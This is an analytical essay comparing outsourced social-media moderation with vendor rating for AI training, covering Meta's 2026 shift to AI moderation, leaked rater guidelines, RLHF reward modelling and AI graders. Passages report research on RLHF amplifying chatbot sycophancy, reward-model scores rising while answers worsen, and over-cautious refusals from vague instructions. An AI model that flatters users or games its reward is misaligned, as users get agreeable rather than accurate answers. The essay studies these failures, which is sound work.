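In 2026 Meta began to replace much of its vendors' work with AI. It announced in March that it would rely less on vendors over the next few years and strengthen its own systems and workforce (Meta, 2026). It said that the Community Standards would not change, that its experts would design, train and check the new systems, and that people would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

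In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta also wrote that the systems worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while its earlier methods had covered about 80 languages. If so, far fewer posts would be in languages Meta could not moderate. Meta wrote that it would use the systems across its apps once it had seen them consistently do better than its existing methods. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, a reprint of Bloomberg's story, quotes Meta as if they already did.

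*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarized a Financial Times report that, by June, AI was handling half of Meta's content review and would handle 90 percent by the end of the year. But *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) applied the 90 percent target only to specific content formats. A Chinese account of the report, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026), also limited the target to certain types of content. It said that language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review, according to four people familiar with the matter, and that appeals still usually went to people.

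In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Users found it harder to get these mistakes corrected. Some teams had only two-thirds or half of their former staff. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact other teams about a problem before learning that Meta had disbanded them.

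Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average, and found 10 percent more real violations. It did not say who decided what counted as a mistake, or whether the humans worked for vendors. If humans got 15 percent of removals wrong, which is within the range Meta estimated for December 2024, 13 percent fewer mistakes would still leave about 13 percent wrong.

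Both sides could be right about the errors. Suppose 90 percent of decisions are in languages the systems handle well, where the systems make 20 percent fewer mistakes than people do. In the other 10 percent, they make 50 percent more. If people are equally accurate in both groups, the systems will make 13 percent fewer mistakes overall, even though users in the smaller languages are much worse off.

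The one outside count is difficult to interpret. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate in 2026 was more than six times the 2025 rate. But some of the accounts may have broken the rules, and the number recorded may depend on how many people know about the group. Important political events in several countries could also have led to more takedowns.

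None of this isolates the effect of outsourcing, because Meta replaced its vendors' moderators with software rather than with its own employees. If decisions improved, it might be because a language model can process hundreds of pages of rules in seconds, which neither contractors nor employees could do. Any decline might have occurred because the model is worse at interpreting human behavior than a contractor in Manila.

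The vendors' influence may also have persisted through Meta's AI. According to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), Meta first used Google's Gemini for moderation, then switched to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. Vendor staff probably made most of those decisions, so the model may have learned some of their local rulings.

Meta was also cutting its own staff. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that the 8,000 layoffs Meta announced in May included members of its integrity teams, which deal with harmful content. Some of the problems employees described in November may therefore have come from losing experienced colleagues rather than from the move to AI. Meta had also changed its rules and cut back its automatic scanning in 2025, so the period before the move to AI is not a stable baseline.

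Even so, Roberts's explanation that knowledge gets stuck between companies does not cover the complaint about disbanded teams, because the employee who went looking for those teams already worked for Meta. Hiring every moderator directly would not have helped, since the people who could have answered were no longer in those jobs.

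## Whether AI labeling works under the same conditions

Roberts, Facebook and Gillespie were all explaining mistakes about social media posts, but little in their explanations is peculiar to posts. AI companies also write a policy in one place and pay people elsewhere to apply it. One can therefore argue from precedent that their policies will drift too, if four things are true:

1. The company rewrites its policy on AI behavior as working instructions for raters.
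2. Vendor staff apply those instructions without access to the people who wrote them.
3. The company checks the ratings by how often raters agree with each other or with an auditor.
4. The instructions change faster than raters can absorb them.

At Facebook, rewriting the policy created gaps between its wording and its purpose, and frequent changes created more. Those gaps stayed hidden because moderators couldn't talk to the people who wrote the policy and audits were based on agreement. An AI company whose raters could talk to the people who write their instructions would still produce some bad instructions, but it would probably hear about them sooner.

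### What Meta told its chatbot raters

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behavior when building and training the company's chatbots, according to *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), Dawn's reprint of the Reuters story. The document listed Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, as its approvers. Meta confirmed that it was authentic.

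The document allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, and to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". It banned hate speech but made an exception that let the chatbot write a paragraph arguing that black people are dumber than white people. The chatbot could also write an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had chlamydia, as long as it said the claim was untrue.

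Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them. He admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters asked about, and it had no comment on the examples about race and the royal family.

If the approvers knew about the examples involving children, Meta had adopted a bad policy, and this was not drift. The examples are hard to explain as a slip, because the document forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote it had thought about where to draw the line. But senior staff may well have approved the 200-page document without reading every example. In that case, Meta was in much the same position as Facebook in Myanmar, where headquarters believed it had one policy but the written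 instructions contained another.

Meta's reaction doesn't settle whether the passages were errors, because it removed them only after Reuters asked about them and had an obvious reason to call them errors. A letter from Senator Markey's office similarly complained that Meta had used the guidelines internally and left them unchanged until the press exposed them. Another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, later conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder (2025).

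The document closely resembles the moderation rulebooks in form. It is about as long as Facebook's 2018 guidelines on hate speech, teaches by example, and relies heavily on proxies. The table lists four of these proxies, with a guess at what each was for.

| What Meta probably wanted to prevent | What the document told people to look for | Where the proxy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident medical or legal advice | Definitive language such as "I recommend" | The same advice worded as what most doctors would do |
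| Deception | No statement that the content is false | A screenshot that leaves out the statement |
| Disturbing images of violence against the elderly | Death or gore | A realistic picture of an old man being kicked |
| Sexual treatment of children | Words suggesting that a child under 13 is desirable | Romantic talk that avoids those words |

The two kinds of document also require different judgments from the people applying them. A Facebook moderator mostly had to decide whether to leave a post up or take it down. A chatbot can respond to a request in many ways, so the Meta document sometimes suggested a substitute. For example, if a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless with her hands over her breasts, the chatbot could instead produce one of her holding an enormous fish.

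The document also stated that the answers it allowed were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. It could help a rater rule out an answer, but it helped much less in choosing between two acceptable ones, which is the usual task when raters compare answers.

Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material was morally different from producing it oneself. Facebook could defend leaving up a racist argument by saying it wanted to give people a voice. That defense is weaker when Meta's own product generates the argument, although users still have an interest in getting answers to offensive questions.

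### Looser instructions at other companies

OpenAI's instructions seem to leave more to the rater's judgment. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described leaked guides for hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. One guide calls for replies that reflect what the user intends, give accurate help, and are "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

This is a standard, the kind of language that Dave Willner tried to remove from Facebook's guidelines. Forty college students would probably not agree on what is appropriately warm. The contractors were also supposed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and what one rater sees as warmth another may see as flattery.

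Microsoft's contractors use a mixture of rules and standards when they compare two versions of an image that the company's Copilot chatbot has edited. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), which summarizes documents leaked to the news site 404 Media, lists four criteria. The contractors judge whether the edit follows the user's instructions, whether it leaves the rest of the image alone, whether it has visible flaws, and how good it is overall.

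None of these criteria covers whether Copilot should have made the edit. Contractors saw requests to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, and an edit that did this neatly could score very well. Microsoft may screen out such edits by other means. But if the company relies on the ratings to discourage them, raters who follow their instructions perfectly could encourage them instead.

There is strong evidence that AI companies turn their policies into working instructions, but much weaker evidence that these instructions are generally as rigid as Facebook's. Looser instructions avoid some absurd results but make it more likely that each vendor site will settle on its own interpretation.

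### Who does the rating

Vendors supply much of the workforce. According to an internal document that Cox (2026) cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that hires contractors to train AI. To review chatbot conversations, Meta has hired people through Alignerr and Outlier, two recruitment platforms for such work, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune.

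Google does not publish how many people rate its AI. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* came from about 1,800 raters at the vendor GlobalLogic alone. An estimate in *The Nation* (2025) put the total at up to 12,000 raters across seven to ten contractors.

Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, supplied moderators to Facebook and labelers to OpenAI during roughly the same period, as Time magazine reported in 2022 and 2023. The labelers classified descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for such text. This work was closer to moderation than to rating a chatbot's answers. Sama's work for both companies therefore shows that the labor market overlaps, but not that raters apply a behavior policy the way moderators applied Facebook's.

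Some individual workers also do both moderation and labeling. In the 2023 survey for *AURA*, 36 of the 67 respondents labeled data, and 24 of those 36 also moderated content. The researchers found respondents through contacts and referrals, so the proportion may be quite different in the workforce as a whole. Someone who does both jobs might get used to following the letter of a rule in moderation without asking what it is for, and do the same when rating.

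### Whether raters can reach the authors

It is harder to find out what happens when a rater has a question. In 2023 Google's contractors had only a comment box. OpenAI's more recent contractors ask one another for advice on Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Cox, their guide includes instructions to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. This lets them report a troubling conversation but may not help them find out how warm a reply should be.

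The closest parallel to one of Facebook's local rulings is a spreadsheet from Surge AI, a vendor that supplied contractors to train Anthropic's Claude models. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that the spreadsheet listed which websites these contractors could use. More than 120 sites were permitted, including those of several universities and government archives, according to infoDOCKET (2025). Others, such as The New York Times and Reddit, were off limits.

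Anthropic said that Surge had created the spreadsheet without its involvement, and that it had not known the document existed until that day. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* quotes this statement and adds that Surge declined to comment on the point. If Anthropic was right, people training Claude followed a rule that the client had never seen, and many probably assumed it came from Anthropic.

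The list of reputable sources may not have been policy drift. It may have served Anthropic's purposes well, and nobody has pointed to a rating it made worse. But Anthropic learned of the list from a journalist, much as Facebook learned that its Myanmar guidelines contradicted its own ban.

Surge also had safety guidelines covering medical advice, hate speech, violence and other subjects. Futurism reported that they were last updated in July 2024. It is unclear whether any client wrote or approved them. If Surge used one set of guidelines for several AI companies, its own views about what a chatbot should refuse could have influenced all of their models.

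The companies' replies to reporters have mostly concerned employment. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions, according to HR Grapevine (2025). OpenAI told AFP (2025) that it takes action when its contract terms are not met. Because reporters had asked about pay and conditions, these answers don't show how questions about the instructions are passed along.

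Some of those conditions do affect whether raters can learn from one another. A GlobalLogic rater told reporters that the company's social forums made staff feel "less robotic and more human". Ricardo Levario, a teacher who became a rater there, lost his job after he continued to use the forums. He says he lost it days after filing a whistleblower complaint, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Raters who discuss their work can spread a wrong interpretation, as Cognizant's moderators sometimes did, but they can also discover that an instruction is unclear.

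AFP reported that almost 250 people who had helped train Google's Gemini lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025. If the vendor still had about 1,800 raters, that was roughly one in seven. They took with them whatever they had learned about applying Google's instructions.

Raters have sometimes worked much more closely with the people who write their instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early model called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors worked on it, and OpenAI's researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room.

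Labeling projects have since grown much larger. If each contractor asks one question a week, 40 contractors send the researchers eight questions each working day, and 10,000 contractors send 2,000. To answer them all, a company has to put someone between the contractors and the researchers, and that person may work for the vendor. It is plausible that raters on today's largest projects lack access to the researchers, but the direct testimony comes from a handful of people and is mostly about Google in 2023.

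### How companies check the ratings

The InstructGPT paper describes how OpenAI checked its raters. OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often their choices matched its researchers', with a rough cutoff of 75 percent. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and a second group, who produced none of it, agreed about 77 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

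These figures are well below the Phoenix site's 92 percent, but they measure consistency between raters rather than agreement with an auditor. Choosing the better of two decent answers is also harder than recognizing a harmless post.

Measuring agreement is a good way to catch raters who are not trying. One contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Suppose honest raters agree 73 percent of the time, and an auditor checks 55 of each rater's choices between two answers. An honest rater will match the auditor on about 40 of them, and someone choosing at random will match on 27 or 28. If the company investigates everyone with fewer than 34 matches, it will catch about 95 percent of the random raters and wrongly suspect two or three percent of the honest ones.

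Agreement among raters is much less useful when the instructions leave something out, because the raters may all fill the gap in the same wrong way and still agree. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that underspecified instructions to labelers could lead to unwanted behavior, such as the model giving advice on committing crimes or being too cautious about harmless requests.

The annotators who objected when a model changed the subject instead of refusing would have failed an audit against the reference labels, even though the written policy did not settle whether a model could do that.

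In OpenAI's newer projects, some contractors review other contractors' work, but the leaked instructions that Cox quotes are about catching people who use AI to do the job. The instructions tell reviewers to look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They also tell reviewers not to use detection software, which the document calls unreliable, and not to explain to raters what made them suspicious. Mercor said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

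The ban matters for any check based on agreement between raters, because two people who ask the same chatbot which answer is better will often submit the same reply. Raters could then appear more consistent because fewer of them were using their own judgment, and the company would train its model on a chatbot's preferences while believing they came from people.

One anonymous contractor said that using AI was "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. If that is true, OpenAI's raters have less reason to copy an auditor's mistakes than Cognizant's moderators did, because they are less likely to lose their jobs over an ordinary disagreement. But this is one person's impression, and other projects may have stricter rules.

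Public statements add little. OpenAI told Cox about software that removes personal information before contractors see a conversation, and Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models. There is good evidence that OpenAI used agreement to select and assess its raters in 2022. Whether the large AI companies still rely on agreement, and how heavily, is mostly guesswork.

### How quickly the instructions change

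During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI told contractors producing training data to value helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who did both jobs would have had to reverse some of her judgments about helpful but false answers. OpenAI made this change on purpose and reported it, so it was not drift.

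Meta's guidelines on children also changed more than once. The company removed passages in August 2025, then announced what Otway called "interim changes" to how its chatbots deal with minors and said more permanent ones would follow. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, Business Insider later obtained revised guidelines that Meta's contractors were reportedly using. These changes show that instructions change under pressure, but they do not fully support the argument, because raters can easily learn a ban on flirting with children.

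No known record of raters' instructions is comparable to the list of revisions in Facebook's training deck on hate speech. This premise has the weakest support of the four.

Raters may have to learn several sets of instructions, which could affect them much as frequent revisions affect moderators. OpenAI's contractors choose tasks from a dashboard, and some people work for several AI companies. Suppose a contractor joins four projects in a year, each with 75 pages of instructions. Even if no company revises anything, she has to learn 300 pages, an amount within the range of what a Facebook moderator received in updates. She may also apply a rule from one project to another whose client wants something different.

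Instructions can also change too slowly. A vendor that keeps using old guidelines after the client has changed its mind would repeat Facebook's problem with outdated guidance. Frequent updates would fix this.

### What red-teamers have in common with moderators

Gillespie and colleagues draw several further lessons for red-teaming from moderation. In both fields, companies began with their own employees' sense of what was harmful. Early platform staff often underestimated harms to women and minorities, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that AI companies could do the same. Red teams have had to invent their own lists of harms, and the companies seldom explain how they decide what to include.

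The essay contrasts two groups of outside testers. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test it. Most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. In early research, Anthropic hired several hundred untrained people to provoke its chatbot and judge whether its replies were harmful, so the same people found the failures and decided what counted as a failure.

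Gillespie and colleagues add that it is unclear how many of the problems testers find get fixed. Facebook's moderators had a similar doubt about the questions they escalated. Because Gillespie and colleagues' piece is an essay, it offers reasons to investigate AI companies but cannot show that the companies are making the same mistakes. Outsiders will find such an investigation difficult. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a workshop proposal whose organizers included Sarah T. Roberts and a researcher from OpenAI, notes that non-disclosure agreements often hide red-teaming work.

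Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested AI models or worked closely with those who did. More than half had under a year of experience. They described resistance and inertia inside their organizations, and said that subtle risks to vulnerable users often weren't visible until after a product's release. Only two worked for independent testing companies, and six worked inside technology companies. Some obstacles therefore have nothing to do with outsourcing, as at Facebook.

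A red-teamer succeeds by finding a failure nobody else has thought of, so the company has less reason to want uniform behavior from red-teamers than from raters. The pressure toward uniform decisions that made Facebook's rules so rigid should therefore be weaker in red-teaming.

### Evidence against the parallel

AI companies have been more open about the purpose of their policies than early Facebook was. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude. Anyone can compare a chatbot's behavior with these documents, and raters who can read them can also use them to check a strange instruction from a vendor.

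The guides that OpenAI's contractors worked from became public only through a leak, and Meta declined to give Reuters its revised standards. After 2018, Facebook also had both published rules and unpublished guidance, and it lost the Öcalan exception in the unpublished guidance.

Many raters also have more relevant expertise than the typical moderator. Mercor says it hires people for their expertise and judgment. GlobalLogic's "super raters" include writers and teachers, who score, edit and rewrite Gemini's answers, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. A chemist can judge whether an answer about chemistry is correct, but she has no special authority on how readily a chatbot should discuss poisons, and may have stronger opinions about it than a layperson.

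Expertise does not guarantee care, either. A contractor who was dismissed for using AI told Cox that the work brought "no joy" and no sense of contributing to society. Cognizant's moderators in Phoenix had far less time for each decision, but they at least knew that a mistake could leave a threat online.

Some raters may be in closer contact with the companies than Google's were in 2023. The Nation reported that GlobalLogic's workers support Google engineers on projects such as Gemini. This could mean that they talk regularly or only that the engineers use the ratings. The moderators at MegaTech met the policy staff nearly every week and still could not change a rule they thought was wrong.

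The task itself may be the strongest evidence against the parallel. Before OpenAI's contractors rate replies, they read the user's prompt and write a summary of what they think the user wants. They sometimes also see notes on the user's past use of ChatGPT. Facebook's moderators often had no such context and recorded their reasons by choosing from a menu. Writing the summary makes the rater think about the purpose of a reply before judging it. The summaries also let policy staff see why a rater went wrong, provided someone at OpenAI reads a sample of them.

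## What changes when a judgment trains a model

When a Facebook moderator wrongly removed a post, the user who wrote it could usually appeal. A rater who picks the worse of two chatbot answers affects people only indirectly, because the company pools that choice with thousands of others to train a model. The model then answers questions that no rater has seen. The people who get those answers have no decision to appeal, and they never see the answers that better ratings would have produced.

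### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. Answer A explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, and suggests checking with a pharmacist. Answer B only tells him to see a doctor. The company's policy is to give useful medical information, so a rater should choose A.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the three stages of the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a general language model on examples of good conversations. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their recorded choices, or labels. The reward model scores an answer to a question by predicting how much raters would like it. In the last stage, the chatbot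 answers a large set of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot's behavior from changing too much during this stage.

Raters don't take part in the last stage, when the reward model scores answers based on features that correlated with raters' earlier choices. If raters preferred an answer because it sent the user to a doctor, the reward model may also give high scores to answers that send people to a doctor for a minor problem such as a blister.

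Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a case from OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. When ranking replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, some raters favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people elsewhere. A chatbot trained on these rankings could give that number to a user in Nairobi, although no rater had considered whether it would help her.

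### Scattered mistakes and shared misreadings

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores. If q is the share of raters who choose A over B, a reward model trained with this formula learns to make A's score minus B's score equal to the natural logarithm of q/(1−q). This difference is zero when raters split evenly and negative when most prefer B.

Suppose raters understand the policy but make random mistakes 20 percent of the time. Then q is 0.8 and the gap is ln(4), or about +1.39, so the model still learns to prefer A.

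Now suppose that 60 percent of the labels come from a vendor site with a local ruling that the better answer to any question naming a medicine is the one that sends the user to a doctor. Everyone there chooses B, and all the other raters correctly choose A. Then q is 0.4, the gap is −0.41, and the model learns to prefer B, even though an audit at the site would find perfect agreement among its raters.

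Training then exaggerates the gap. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The last column of the table assumes that λ is 0.25 and that the chatbot gave A and B equally often before training.

| Source of the labels | q | Learned gap | Share of A answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters make 20 percent random mistakes | 0.80 | +1.39 | 99.6% |
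| 15 percent from the site, the rest correct | 0.85 | +1.73 | 99.9% |
| 40 percent from the site, the rest with 20 percent random mistakes | 0.48 | −0.08 | 42% |
| 60 percent from the site, the rest correct | 0.40 | −0.41 | 16% |

In the last row, 40 percent of the labels favor A, but the trained chatbot gives A only 16 percent of the time. Some developers instead have a model draft several answers and show the user the one with the highest score. With eight drafts, each equally likely to be A or B, the user would get B unless all eight were A, a 1 in 256 chance, even if B scored only slightly higher than A.

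Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed the same process for chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs. If raters favor agreeable answers, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher, and training then makes them more common. In the experiments, these reward gaps were common and changed the model's behavior in every setup tested. The effect is small when a model already gives the same answer nearly every time. A chatbot that gave A 99 percent of the time before training would still give it 95 percent of the time in the table's worst case. The damage would be greatest on questions where the model's answers were split, which are probably where the company most needs a policy.

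Collecting more labels helps correct mistakes that raters make independently. If each rater errs 20 percent of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 6 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 is wrong less than once in 2,000 times. But more labels from the same mix of sites leave q at 0.4 and only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 may provide only as much information as 48 independent raters if judgments within each group are modestly correlated. Their numbers are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

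Experiments in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) support the claim that random mistakes do little harm. A reward model performed nearly as well with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted as with clean ones. It also held up when the labels shifted systematically, but that result does not remove the worry about local rulings, because the labels were graded. A shift along a scale can leave the better answer ahead, whereas a local ruling can reverse the order.

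Real mistakes are also less random than the example assumes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels in a common set of human comparisons are unreliable, and finds more disagreement on complex or ambiguous questions. If those mistakes were random, q would be 0.61 and the gap would still favor A. However, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Careless raters can therefore have much the same effect as a site with a local ruling.

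The calculation also simplifies by assuming that many raters judge the same pair. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the reward model had to learn from similar questions instead. The calculation further assumes that the reward model fits the labels exactly, that everyone at the site follows the ruling, and that A and B are the only possible answers. Companies also train their models on more than human ratings.

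Sixty percent is also a large share for one site. If the highest estimate of Google's workforce is right, GlobalLogic's roughly 1,800 raters made up about 15 percent of it. The table shows that a site of that size would not reverse the preference for A. But a single site could easily supply most of the labels for one language or specialized subject.

### The lost exception as training data

Content moderation already had this problem, because Facebook trained some of its detection software on moderators' decisions. For three years, moderators did not have the exception that allowed users to discuss Abdullah Öcalan's prison conditions. If they removed posts that the exception allowed, the software could have learned that such posts break the rules. It would then have flagged more of them, and moderators who did not know about the exception would have confirmed the flags. Software did flag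 the post in the Öcalan case, but there is no evidence that it did so because of moderators' earlier mistakes.

The Oversight Board advised Facebook to check its automated systems and, where necessary, to exclude training data that came from these mistakes. It also advised adding new data that reflected the restored exception. Facebook refused in August 2021. According to Meta's published reply, moderators answer a series of guiding questions about each post, and their answers help train the software. The lost exception was in supplementary material with details and examples, not in the questions, so the company concluded that no training data came directly from it and that its absence had not affected the automated systems.

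This conclusion does not follow, because the software learned from moderators' answers, and the exception could have changed those answers. Suppose one question asked whether the post supported a banned person. For the post about Öcalan's isolation, a moderator who knew the exception would have answered no, but one who did not would probably have answered yes, and the software would have learned from that answer. The same reply says that the supplementary material makes moderators' decisions more accurate, so losing part of it probably affected what they entered.

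Facebook may have had better arguments. If the guiding questions asked only for plain facts, such as whether a post showed a banned person, the exception would not have changed the answers, but Facebook did not publish the questions in its reply. The affected posts may also have been too few to influence the software much, though Facebook had told the Board that it could not count them. That inability would also have made it hard to delete exactly the right examples. Facebook could still have searched the removed posts for the names of imprisoned people on its banned list and had specialists relabel the matching posts.

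The Oversight Board later rated the reply "Not Comprehensive" and classed the recommendation as omitted, declined or reframed. It repeated the advice in a later decision about a removed post that did not refer to any banned group or person, and wrote that mistakes of this sort seemed to be "all too frequent".

### What an AI company can do that Facebook could not

Facebook needed its moderators to agree so that it treated users alike. An AI company has less need for agreement because training can tolerate a good deal of scattered disagreement between raters, so the company can tell raters what a rule is for and let them interpret it. A rigid rule reduces scattered disagreement, but when it fits a case badly, all the raters make the same mistake, which is usually worse for training than the disagreement would have been.

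The company's reasons are often already available. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises people transparency about the important rules for its models and the reasons behind them. But the pressure to write detailed instructions remains. Mu and colleagues write that researchers must take great care to make safety instructions specific enough for different raters to reach the same judgment. In their simplified example, a refusal with a short apology scores 7, and raters deduct a point for each fault, such as judgmental language.

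The researchers had good reason for this, because raters with vague instructions may fall back on the same bias, as some apparently did with the hotline number. Explaining the purpose would also help, since a rater who knows the reply should connect the user with support right away is more likely to wonder which country the user is in.

Companies can also relabel their data. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) did this with a common set of human comparisons. Software picked the five most important safety rules for each question and its two answers, relabeled the comparison by those rules, and trained a new reward model on the result. The paper concludes that this method can improve on human labels. An AI company can correct all of its chatbot's future answers at once, but it cannot take back the ones already given. Similarly, Facebook could restore a removed post,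 but not the discussion it might have started three years earlier.

To do so, it has to know which labels are wrong. In the third row of the table, deleting the site's labels would raise the gap from −0.08 to +1.39, but the company could delete them only if it had recorded which site each label came from. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets available for study often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch raters whose labels change over time. These would expose the ruling about medicines only if somebody included a question that named a medicine.

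Another advantage is that a company can test a model before the public uses it. OpenAI's alignment blog describes how the company prepares tests of whether a model follows the Model Spec. For each test question, people label some hypothetical answers as compliant or not, and an AI grader scores the same answers against a written rubric. When the results differ, staff work out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. This is better than the Phoenix audit, where the moderator took the blame by default.

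Tests can still miss things. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether each behavior in a specification has a matching test. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses avoiding destructive actions on data but does not clearly test whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. A company that lost an exception, as Facebook did, might never write a test for that exception. Random questions would not help much, because a subject that comes up once in 10,000 questions has only a 39 percent chance of appearing in a random test of 5,000. High scores from the reward model are no substitute for tests, either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments in which those scores kept rising after the answers had begun to get worse by a better measure.

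A more promising approach is to look for questions on which models disagree. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Five OpenAI models all broke the Model Spec on 9.7 percent of the questions where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they differed least. Many of these failures came from contradictions or ambiguities in the spec.

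A company can also give the written policy directly to a model, with no raters in between. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, constitutional AI. A model criticizes and revises answers using written principles, and then a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better. No vendor can add its own rulings, and a change in the wording can take effect the same day.

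Mu and colleagues found that models classify narrow points more accurately than they apply a whole policy, so they broke OpenAI's safety policy into statements that an AI grader could mark true or false, such as "Response contains a short apology." They labeled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. A model trained with this grader scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings. Dave Willner preferred rules about orange hats to rules about ugly clothes for a similar reason: narrow rules are easier to apply accurately. However, an AI grader with a list of narrow statements can apply a brittle rule as faithfully as any human moderator.

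Models given the same text can still interpret it differently. Zhang and colleagues gave the full Model Spec to three AI graders, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had them judge 5,000 answers. Each pair of graders agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the answers, and the kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements came from different interpretations. One grader accepted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution because it contained nothing false, while another considered the omission itself inaccurate. These questions were deliberately hard, but newer graders in *ContextAdapt* (2026) also had kappas of only 0.40 to 0.58 on whether a model had reached the right outcome. Clearer rules seem to help. A panel of AI judges became more consistent when He and colleagues rewrote ambiguous rules and told the judges how to interpret them,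 and in *SciIntBench* (2026) two graders with a specific rubric on research integrity agreed 96 percent of the time. Yet each matched the consensus of three human raters only about 91 percent of the time. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues found a similar problem with Thai bar exam essays in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). Three AI graders agreed with each other much more than the human examiners did, because they had converged on the majority's reading of the marking rules and ignored the minority's.

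If a company uses a single AI grader, any misreading of the policy affects all of the company's labels, probably a larger share than any one vendor site would supply. Using several graders at least makes it easy to find the passages they read differently. The agreement rates in Zhang and colleagues' study imply that the three graders disagreed on about 42 percent of the answers, or roughly 2,100. At 15 minutes each, the people who wrote the policy could review these answers in about 520 hours, or three months' work for one person. The review would miss the answers that all three graders had misjudged in the same way.
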